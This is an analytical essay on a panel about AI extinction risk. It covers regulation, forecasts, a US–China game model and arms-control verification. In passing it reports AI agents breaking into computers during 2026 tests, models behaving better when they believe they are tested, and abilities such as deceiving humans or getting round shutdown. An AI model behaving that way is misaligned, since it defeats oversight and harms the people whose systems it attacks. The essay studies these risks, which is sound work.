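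The best-developed sceptical position is that AI is a normal technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the case in a 2025 essay called *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity as normal too, so they are not saying that AI will change little. Their argument has three main parts:

- **Adoption takes decades.** Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Hospitals and banks will also need time to adopt AI, and people can find its flaws along the way.
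- **AI has to earn responsibility.** Nobody will give a system power over something important until it has proved reliable at something less important, so a dangerous goal would probably come to light early.
- **People can control AI without perfect alignment.** They can monitor it, audit it and restrict what it has access to, as they already do with other risky technologies.

The first part is convincing for hospitals, but an AI company does not need to wait for them. It can use its own models to build better ones, and few people have to change how they work for that to happen.

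The 2026 incidents count against the second part of the argument, because nobody gave the models responsibility for the computers they attacked. Models may also behave better when they think they are being tested, so reliable work on small tasks may prove less than it seems to. But people did discover the break-ins, and better security could prevent many of them, as the third part would suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most with Krueger about whether such controls would hold against something much smarter than the people running them.

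Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS in September 2026 that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also called predictions of doom "hurtful". Nvidia earns its money from AI chips, so he has a financial interest in playing down the risk.

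Huang called Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% "not grounded on science". He is right that no measurement supports it, but none supports an estimate of zero either. Huang also exaggerated when he said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. But Hinton did say in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists, which is a reason to be careful with Hinton's predicted dates.

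Hinton replied that nobody would get on a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing. He meant that a rough estimate can be good enough to act on. But this doesn't address Huang's complaint, because a passenger would want to know where the 10% came from.

### Five years or twenty

Krueger said AI companies were trying to reach superintelligence within a couple of years. He thought it might take about five years and would be surprised if it took 20.

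Most experts expected to wait longer. In the survey running that week, the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the survey's panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. Together, these figures imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that does nearly all non-physical work better than a top professional, for no more than five times the cost. Superintelligence would have to be more capable than that, so a 20-year wait for it would not have surprised the typical expert.

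Such forecasts are not very reliable. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, they gave the same chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

Krueger defended his forecast by saying that progress had "consistently exceeded expectations" throughout his career. The surveys support this only for recent years. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecasts earlier for 21 of 32 tasks. But 15 of the 18 tasks that had also been in the 2016 survey had later forecast dates in 2023 than in 2016, so for several years progress had been slower than researchers expected.

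Since then they have tended to be too cautious. In April 2026 the best model could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Krueger's five-year timeline depends largely on AI speeding up AI research. He said the companies already used AI to write almost all their code and were now trying to automate the research itself. In 2023 the median researcher gave about even odds to the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. But the median was only a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at every profession would exist two years after human-level AI, and a 60% chance after 30 years.

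In interviews and surveys that METR (2025) published, AI experts and superforecasters described what evidence would make them expect AI to speed up AI research. They thought scores above human level on day-long research tasks would be weak evidence, since many already expected such scores by 2027. They would revise their forecasts much more if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. Such a result would be good evidence for Krueger's five-year forecast, because it would show that AI can do the work his forecast depends on.

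Hinton told Newsnight that he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps 10 or less. He expects countries to cooperate eventually, because none of them wants AI to replace people, but he does not know whether they will do so in time.

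## Whether governments failed to respond

Three people on the panel thought governments had already wasted years:

- Sanders, speaking as a senator, said that "there has been no serious discussion about this existential threat".
- Krueger said that after three years of loud and clear warnings, "government has done essentially nothing".
- Tegmark called AI in America "less regulated yet powerful than sandwiches", apparently meaning that nothing else so powerful has fewer rules than a sandwich.

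Sanders was wrong about the Senate, which had discussed the threat seriously but had not passed a law to deal with it. Krueger exaggerated, but he was close to right about US federal law. Tegmark was right that AI companies did not need anyone's approval before selling a product, though other laws applied to them. Since April, alarm in Washington has grown and the European Union has gained the power to fine AI companies, but Congress has been much slower to act.

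### What senators had already heard

In July 2023, two months after the statement on extinction risk, Russell, Bengio and Amodei testified before a Senate subcommittee (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). Russell asked how people could "maintain power, forever, over entities" that would eventually be more powerful than they are (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *AI Regulation*, 2023). The Center for AI Policy, a group that wanted stricter AI laws, commended the senators and witnesses for their "substantive discussion of existential risks" (*Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, 2023).

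That December, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a forum on AI's long-term risks and "preventing doomsday scenarios". He set aside one hour for the risks and one for solutions (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI (*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, 2023). Schumer also asked the participants for their "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI would be disastrous for humanity. Their answers varied widely, and some declined to give one, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

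The subject came up again a week before the panel, at the hearing on Chinese theft of intellectual property. According to her research centre, CSET (2026), Toner told Senator Josh Hawley that staying ahead of China would not benefit Americans if it came "at the expense of AI overrunning the entire planet". Sanders quoted her remarks from the hearing in the same speech in which he said there had been no serious discussion.

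His case would have been stronger if he had said that the Senate lost interest. Schumer's forum was one of nine the Senate AI Working Group held in autumn 2023, and most of the others covered subjects such as jobs, elections and privacy. According to the commentary Zvi quotes, senators had shifted their focus from reining in AI to expanding it by the time of Altman's first major hearing of Trump's second term.

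Members of the House were worried too. At a subcommittee roundtable on 16 April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us but that the government should seriously fund safety research. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Dave Min, who took part, reports that Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, had no faith in Congress to pass common-sense guardrails.

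Frost had reason to doubt it, because in September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to the Department of Energy for testing. Developers could not deploy a system commercially until it met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department would also collect data on the likelihood of "loss-of-control scenarios", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025).

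The bill was close to what Tegmark asked for, but nobody on the panel mentioned it. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action after that.

### What governments had done by April 2026

Krueger said "government", but he went on to talk about "our government" and the Senate, so he was probably thinking of Washington. Other governments had done more:

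| Measure | Does it address loss of control? | What it required of companies in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | Yes | Nothing, because Trump had repealed it |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes | Nothing, because Congress had not passed it |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents |
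| Declarations at AI summits | Some do | Nothing, because they are voluntary |

President Biden's 2023 order required companies to notify the government when they trained very powerful models, including any that could evade human control through deception, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials information but no power to stop a release. Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, so it was in force for almost 15 of the 36 months Krueger was talking about.

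After the repeal, no federal law required a company to check whether it could control its AI. Federal officials kept working on the subject, and in February 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on standards for AI agents, which the World Internet Conference report lists among national measures. But companies can ignore such standards unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

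California went further with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own plan. This gives some legal force to the kind of promises that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made voluntarily. But each company writes its own plan and can change it if it publishes its reasons.

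Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Under that bill, developers could not have begun training a powerful model until they were able to shut it down completely. Krueger could have cited the veto as evidence for his charge.

The EU AI Act is the strongest of these laws. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies may sign an official code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code lists loss of control as one of four such risks. In April 2026 the European Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking these rules, a power it was due to gain in August.

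The summits produced promises and some useful institutions. At the first, in Britain in 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions problems of control but is not binding. Britain set up what is now AISI at about the same time. It can find dangerous behaviour, as it did in July 2026, but it cannot order a company to withdraw a model.

### Sandwiches, medicines and cars

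Tegmark imagined a health inspector finding 17 rats in his kitchen and forbidding him to sell sandwiches. He tells the inspector that he will instead sell AI girlfriends for 10-year-olds, an AI that teaches terrorists to make bioweapons, and a superintelligence he doesn't know how to control. The inspector has to admit that all this is legal.

Tegmark was right that no inspector could stop the sale in advance, but "legal" is too strong. Customers can sue companies over dangerous products, and teaching someone to make a biological weapon is a federal crime if you know that they intend to use it for violence, though a company that sells a chatbot to millions of people would rarely know that. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to have safeguards for children and for users who talk about suicide. Unlike China, it has not banned artificial partners for children.

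His remedy was to make AI companies meet safety standards before they ship a product, as restaurants, drug companies and carmakers do. These industries actually work under quite different rules:

- A sandwich shop needs a permit and gets inspections, but nobody approves each new sandwich.
- An American carmaker certifies that its own cars meet federal standards. The regulator tests some of them later and can order a recall.
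- A drug company must prove to the regulator that each new medicine is safe and effective before it can sell it.

Only rules like those for medicines would do what Tegmark wants, because they would require a company to prove its case to someone else. Self-certification would let the company judge its own superintelligence, and a recall would be useless if the system had escaped the company's control.

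Nobody yet knows what that proof would look like. An inspector can count rats, but, as Krueger has pointed out, current tests cannot show that an AI is safe. A strict regulator would have to reject every superintelligence until researchers solved this problem, so Tegmark's "step one" would amount to the prohibition on superintelligence that he and Zeng already support.

Requiring approval before sale would work better for ordinary products, because regulators can write clearer tests for them. Tegmark expected companies to put more effort into AI that cures cancer once they saw that it was much easier to get approved than an AI girlfriend for children. That is plausible, since a company has little reason to build something it cannot sell.

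### Megan Garcia's account

Sanders told Tegmark that AI companies oppose laws to protect children, arguing that such laws would make America lose the AI race. Tegmark replied that anyone who says this should talk to Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself.

As Tegmark retold it, Garcia unlocked her son's phone after his death and read his conversations with an AI girlfriend. It had made him promise not to have a human girlfriend and said it wished he could come to it. When he asked what it would say if he came home right now, it urged him to come, according to the transcript in Pekingnology. Tegmark said China was no reason to "legalize this kind of evil for profit."

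Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he died in February 2024. She sued Character.AI, the company behind the chatbot, and Google, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

The case supports Tegmark's argument for testing products before sale. A tester could have posed as a lonely teenager and seen how the chatbot responded, whereas a lawsuit comes only after the harm. The case is also a fairly good counterexample to the companies' argument about China, because keeping children away from artificial girlfriends would hardly slow research on more powerful AI.

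The company could have changed the chatbot or switched it off at any time, so this is not evidence that people could lose control of AI.

### Dangers that arise before a sale

Tegmark's rule would apply when a company is ready to release a model. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and waits a year for approval. It cannot sell the model during that year, but it can run thousands of copies to design a better one. By the time the regulator approves the first model, the company may have a far more dangerous one in its laboratory.

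Companies may be getting close to fully automating AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress interprets their letter as a claim that the companies are close to full automation. That summer's break-ins also happened during tests, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

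A rule about sales would still help, because a company that expects a refusal has less reason to spend billions on training, but it would not be enough by itself. The rules for medicines are a better example. An American drug company must submit its plans to the regulator before it first tests a new drug on people, and the regulator can block the trial. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a company would need permission to train a very powerful model or run one internally.

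SB 53 already covers part of this gap. The largest developers under the law must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but they do not need permission to use the models this way.

### The 95% claim

Tegmark also told the panel that "95% of Americans oppose an uncontrolled race to this dystopian superintelligence". The number comes from a survey his organisation published in October 2025, when he said that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence" (Fortune, 2025).

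The survey's full results are in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. It first gave them a description of "superhuman AI" that mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. Their views on whether companies should develop it were roughly:

- 64% said never, or only after someone has confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe. This includes 30% who said never.
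- 16% gave answers that the firm classed as ambiguous.
- 11% wanted development through normal business processes.
- 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible".
- The remaining 4% presumably had no opinion.

Tegmark seems to have got his 95% by subtracting the 5% from 100, so it includes people who had no opinion and people who were happy for companies to build superhuman AI in the normal way. He could fairly have said that almost two-thirds of Americans oppose building superhuman AI before it is safe.

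The question may also have influenced the answers, because most people had probably thought little about superhuman AI before they read the description. But people who knew more about what AI can do were more cautious. In the group that scored highest on a test of this knowledge, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI now, compared with 49% in the group that scored lowest.

Other surveys found similar majorities for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that in February and March 2026, 65% of Americans said government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% said it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 53% said too little. This is better evidence that the public shared the panel's complaint than Tegmark's figure is, because a university ran the survey and the question was simple. But the survey question was about AI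 in general, so it doesn't show how many people were worried about losing control of it.

### "Bernie-to-Bannon"

Tegmark found hope in what he jokingly called the "Bernie-to-Bannon coalition", which he said had emerged in the previous five months. In early January, about 90 people met secretly at a hotel in New Orleans. They included union representatives, progressive organisers, church leaders and Trump supporters, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026).

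The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute published on 4 March. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice among the supporters. The declaration's 33 principles include keeping humans in charge, denying AI legal personhood, and making executives criminally liable for some serious harms.

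The coalition's members joined for different reasons. Unions want to protect jobs, and religious conservatives worry about families. They can all agree that "Humanity must remain in control of AI", as did 83% of the people polled on the principles, but that slogan does not settle which AI systems to ban. Tegmark's organisation brought the members together, so their alliance is not simply a sign that opinion had shifted by itself.

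The alliance had some practical results. Axios noted that Sanders and Bannon both oppose new data centres. But the alliance had not produced a law on superintelligence by the time of the panel.

### Sanders' briefing and his bill

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September 2026. The speakers were to be Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in. Sanders wrote in the invitation, quoted by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, that "Congress needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue". This was much the same complaint as in April. Curi pointed out that Congress had already held many hearings and briefings on AI.

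The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasted the briefing with the 2023 forums, where senators asked technology executives which rules they could accept. No speaker at the briefing was to come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. That would keep the companies from steering the discussion, but senators would also hear mainly from people who were already worried, as the audience had in April.

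On 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled their bill. It would:

- ban superintelligence permanently;
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules;
- require companies to submit their plans before they develop an advanced system, and to get approval before they deploy it;
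- seek international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere.

The new department would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around shutdown commands. The bill therefore covers the period before a sale, which Tegmark's remedy leaves out. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill defines superintelligence too broadly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A system that only matches people at many tasks is far less powerful than the one Tegmark described, and some products already on sale might qualify. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president said might count as artificial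 general intelligence.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Many existing models can do that if someone asks them to. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, but Congress would need to write narrower definitions to ensure this.

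The bill has support outside Congress. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% backed the proposal and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams. Among Republicans, 63% backed it. But the firm asked about the plan before Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, so respondents could not judge its details.

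The proposal is unlikely to pass. Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in a Congress with Republican majorities, and Trump had told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants action on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

### Europe, the United Nations and 24 countries

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's limit for a single violation.

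The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed break-ins by their agents during tests. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so excludes such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, Europe's law has much the same gap as Tegmark's remedy.

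The United Nations has moved more slowly. Its scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report in July, and governments held their first global dialogue on AI in Geneva that month. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), but he cannot compel them to do so.

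The most systematic check on Krueger's charge comes from the World Internet Conference report that Zeng co-led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and to which Xue contributed. The researchers used public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess how ready 24 countries were to deal with risks from the most advanced AI. They counted the countries with "relatively stable" arrangements for each of 22 tasks. Some of the results were:

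| Task | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Spotting and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international efforts | 14 |
| Sharing information and holding exercises across borders | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | 5 |

The researchers warn against treating the results as a ranking. They chose the countries for their own purposes, so the figures may not represent the world as a whole. A country with good arrangements on paper may also fail to use them.

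Even so, the pattern supports a more precise version of Krueger's claim. Many governments have set standards and joined international discussions, which is more than "essentially nothing". Far fewer are ready to control how companies deploy a dangerous system, and both Tegmark's remedy and Sanders' bill would depend on that ability.

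## Whether the United States and China can hold back together

A government that could restrain its own AI companies might still decide not to because it fears a rival country would keep developing AI. Krueger told the panel that when he says AI is moving too fast, the reply he hears most often is "what about China?"

Tegmark answered that shared danger gives countries a reason to cooperate "even if they don't trust each other at all". He is right only if both governments think the danger is high and each has some assurance that the other will hold back. By December 2026 neither condition seemed to hold. The two governments had agreed to talk about AI, warn each other about serious incidents and keep people involved in major military decisions, but they had not agreed to slow down.

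### The case for racing

People who want the United States to race make four claims:

1. China will not slow down just because the United States does.
2. If China carries on alone, somebody still builds the dangerous AI, so American restraint does little to reduce the danger.
3. Whoever gets there first gains a decisive military and economic lead.
4. The leader also sets the rules for everyone else.

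The Washington Examiner editorial *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, written before the panel, makes most of this case against Sanders' proposed moratorium on data centres. It argues that Beijing has made AI dominance a national objective and tied civilian AI to its military and intelligence services, so an American slowdown "would not be reciprocated". It adds that safety standards "tend to follow power, not precede it".

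The claim about rules should trouble Sanders most. If somebody is going to build superintelligence, anyone who cares about safety should want the more careful country to be far enough ahead that it can slow down to work on safety. Bessent made a similar argument in November, when he said the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

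The first two claims are strong arguments against the United States stopping alone. Anthropic's six-week delay showed how little one company's pause achieves while others keep training, and the same is probably true of countries. But the two claims are not arguments against a joint agreement, which all four panelists wanted in some form.

The other two claims are weaker. The European Union wrote the strictest of the main AI laws without having the leading companies, which were in the United States when it repealed its main federal rules. A lead helps with safety only if the leader is willing to slow down and let it shrink, and a government that fears losing the race will be reluctant to do so. The third claim also assumes that the winner controls what it has built. Tegmark argued that whoever gets there first "gets the honor" of losing control first.

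### Is it a race between two countries?

Xue argued that the real race is a global one between companies to build the best model that is also safe and reliable, rather than a race between the United States and China. He granted that many leading AI companies are American or Chinese, but said a disruptive innovation can change an industry entirely.

He is partly right. Silicon Valley's leaders often say China leaves them no choice, but Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the strongest pressure on them seems to come from one another. Still, the governments do behave like rivals. Washington restricts the chips China can buy, and Xue himself had told Sanders that geopolitics makes it very hard for the major AI countries to design guardrails together.

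His argument also implies that if the United States and China both stopped, a company in a third country could carry on and overtake today's leaders. Tegmark expected both governments to want to prevent that too. They would have some means of doing so, because few companies can make the most advanced chips.

Xue's argument for "safe zones" depends less on who is racing. He reasoned that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". An agent that escaped from a laboratory in Beijing could attack a hospital in Ohio, and American agents have already broken into computers outside their laboratories. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a national security interest in AI safety even if it does not trust China, share its best models or slow down. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua, includes loss of control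 and limited interpretability among the risks that neither country can handle alone. Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) suggests that the two countries should see themselves as "co-risk bearers".

This kind of cooperation is easier to agree on because neither side has to give up much, but that also means it doesn't restrain either side. Two countries could share every safety test they have and still race to build superintelligence.

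### The AI divide

Xue also wanted the two countries to reduce the AI divide, the gap between the few countries and firms with the strongest AI and everyone else. He said it was frightening to imagine a world where a few had the most powerful tool and the rest were "impoverished with nothing".

This sounded like a separate subject on the panel, but it would affect any agreement to hold back. If the United States and China banned superintelligence and told everyone else to obey, other countries might suspect them of protecting a monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 faced the same difficulty with nuclear weapons. Five countries kept their weapons and in return promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, North Korea announced its withdrawal, and all four now have nuclear weapons.

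An AI treaty would probably need a similar offer, and the narrow medical and scientific AI that Tegmark favours would be sensible to share. Sharing chips and training expertise would be riskier, since it would let more countries race. But a country that receives only finished products still depends on whoever supplies them, which was much of Xue's complaint.

### The myth of inevitability

Krueger called the belief that nobody can stop the race "the myth of inevitability". He said nobody could convince him that the US government had told China that AI could kill everyone and that the two countries must stop it. Neither government has published anything to suggest that this happened. Neither the Geneva talks of 2024 nor that year's understanding on nuclear weapons was an offer to stop building more powerful AI.

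So the claim that China would refuse is untested, but that isn't much evidence that China would accept. Krueger thought the main obstacle was a lack of interest and will, and that this obstacle would shrink as people learned about the danger. He compared superintelligence to the alien invasions in films, where humanity unites against the aliens. The COVID-19 pandemic is a less encouraging comparison, because governments facing the same virus competed for masks and vaccines.

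Tegmark said that AI lobbyists, like an invading army, tell people resistance is useless because saying so serves their interests. The claim could still be true, but he has a point about its effect on people who believe it, because a country that is sure its rival will race has a strong reason to race too.

### When shared danger is enough

A simple game can test Tegmark's argument. Two countries each decide once whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 40 from safer kinds of AI. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either races, there is a probability *p* that people lose control, in which case each country loses 1,000. The numbers are invented, but the game shows how the best choice changes as *p* rises.

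If *p* is 2%, a country that races alone can expect 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 78. The other results follow in the same way:

| Chance of losing control | A country's choice | It gets, if the other holds back | It gets, if the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Hold back | 40 | −20 |
| 2% | Race | 78 | 29 |
| 10% | Hold back | 40 | −100 |
| 10% | Race | −10 | −55 |

At 2%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 29 each, though both would prefer the 40 each would get if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The Examiner describes roughly this situation, and knowing about the danger doesn't free the countries from it.

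At 10%, each country does best by holding back if the other does too. Nobody needs to enforce the agreement, because a country that cheated would get −10 instead of 40. This is Tegmark's point, and it is a good one. But if the other country races, the danger exists anyway, and racing at least offers a chance of winning. Mutual restraint and an all-out race are both stable, and the countries could end up in either.

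With these payoffs, restraint becomes stable when *p* passes about 5.5%, the point at which racing alone is worth exactly 40.

Even then, each country has to judge how likely the other is to hold back. When the danger is 10%, holding back leaves a country 50 better off if the other does the same (40 instead of −10) and 45 worse off if the other races (−100 instead of −55). Holding back is the better choice if the other country is more than about 47% likely to hold back (45/95). That threshold is 89% when the danger is 6%, and only 20% when the danger is 20%. The greater the danger the two countries see, the less confident each has to be that the other will hold back. Tegmark was therefore right that they can do without deep trust, but they still need some assurance.

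The result also depends on how bad it is to lose. In the game, losing is worth 0, but many Americans would find a world dominated by the Chinese Communist Party far worse than that, and Beijing fears American dominance. If losing is instead worth -200, then at a danger of 10%, each country needs to be 73% sure that the other will hold back, up from 47%.

The two countries might also gain unequally from holding back. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Suppose joint restraint is worth 60 to the United States, which would keep its lead, and 20 to China. The United States would then prefer restraint once the danger passed 3.6%, but China would want to race until the danger passed 7.3%.

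Safe zones also carry a risk in this game. If joint safety research cut the danger from 10% to 2%, an all-out race would go from disastrous (−55 for each country) to fairly good (29 each). That would be a great improvement, but a country whose rival was holding back would again be tempted to race.

Unlike the players, real governments choose again and again. A country that sees its rival cheating can start racing too, so each has less to gain by cheating. This works only if the other side notices before the cheater has built a decisive lead.

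### What each government fears

Tegmark expected the incentives to align "once it becomes better known in the national security circles" that racing means losing control. Both governments' public statements suggest this had not happened by the autumn.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Xi has said that AI must always stay under human control, which sounds closer to the panel's view. But in September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI's dangers that did not mention human extinction. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Chen worried most about deepfakes and influence operations that could upset social stability, followed by cyberattacks. Opinion in China is not uniform, however, as Xue had told People's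 Daily in July that loss of control worried him most.

Fear of hacking did more than fear of extinction to bring the governments together. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials at first suspected Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model was American hype, or an excuse to restrict China's access. Later they worried that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this gave China a real incentive to agree on how to handle misuse, escalation and crises.

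This supports Tegmark's idea that fear can lead rivals to negotiate even if they don't trust each other. But a country that fears its rival's hacking tools also has a reason to build better ones. Fear of losing control of AI is different, because a country can reduce that danger only by not building such AI and persuading others not to.

### Reagan and Gorbachev

Sanders and Tegmark both pointed to the Cold War. Sanders said Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev understood that nuclear war would be bad for both their countries. Tegmark said they did not deeply trust each other but knew that attacking would be suicide.

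That knowledge helped prevent a nuclear war but not the arms race. When Reagan and Gorbachev first met in 1985, their countries had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them. Each side could build and own the weapons without being destroyed by them. If Tegmark and Krueger are right, superintelligence would be dangerous as soon as someone built it, so a ban would have to stop anyone from building it. Arms control, which took decades, is therefore a better comparison than deterrence.

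The two leaders' main achievement was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Neither side took the other's word for this:

- They exchanged lists of where every missile was, and inspectors visited the sites to check the numbers.
- Inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles.
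- They could visit listed sites at short notice for years afterwards.
- Each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans could X-ray containers as they left.

Butler replied to Sanders that the Soviets "frequently flouted agreements" and that "only credible American force ensured compliance". Butler gave no examples, but there are serious ones. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke a 1972 treaty on missile defence. It also ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing a convention that banned such weapons.

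These cases suggest that detection mattered more than force. American satellites spotted the radar, and after years of complaints the Soviets admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The biological weapons convention had no inspections, and the Soviet programme went on for nearly two decades. The United States was heavily armed throughout, so the cases don't show that force secured compliance.

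Butler's argument about strength in negotiations has better support. The Soviets agreed to give up their medium-range missiles only after the United States had put its own in Europe. But agreements can also break down, and the United States left the resulting INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

The closest parallel to AI may be a failure from the same period, the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on Reagan's planned missile defences to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. It is hard to persuade a country to limit a technology it leads in, and the United States leads in AI.

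### What inspectors could check in AI

It would be better to count computing hardware than trained models, because a model is a file that someone can copy. Training the most powerful models takes many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city and are large enough to see by satellite. The two countries could declare their large data centres, keep a register of advanced chips and let inspectors check the declarations against the register.

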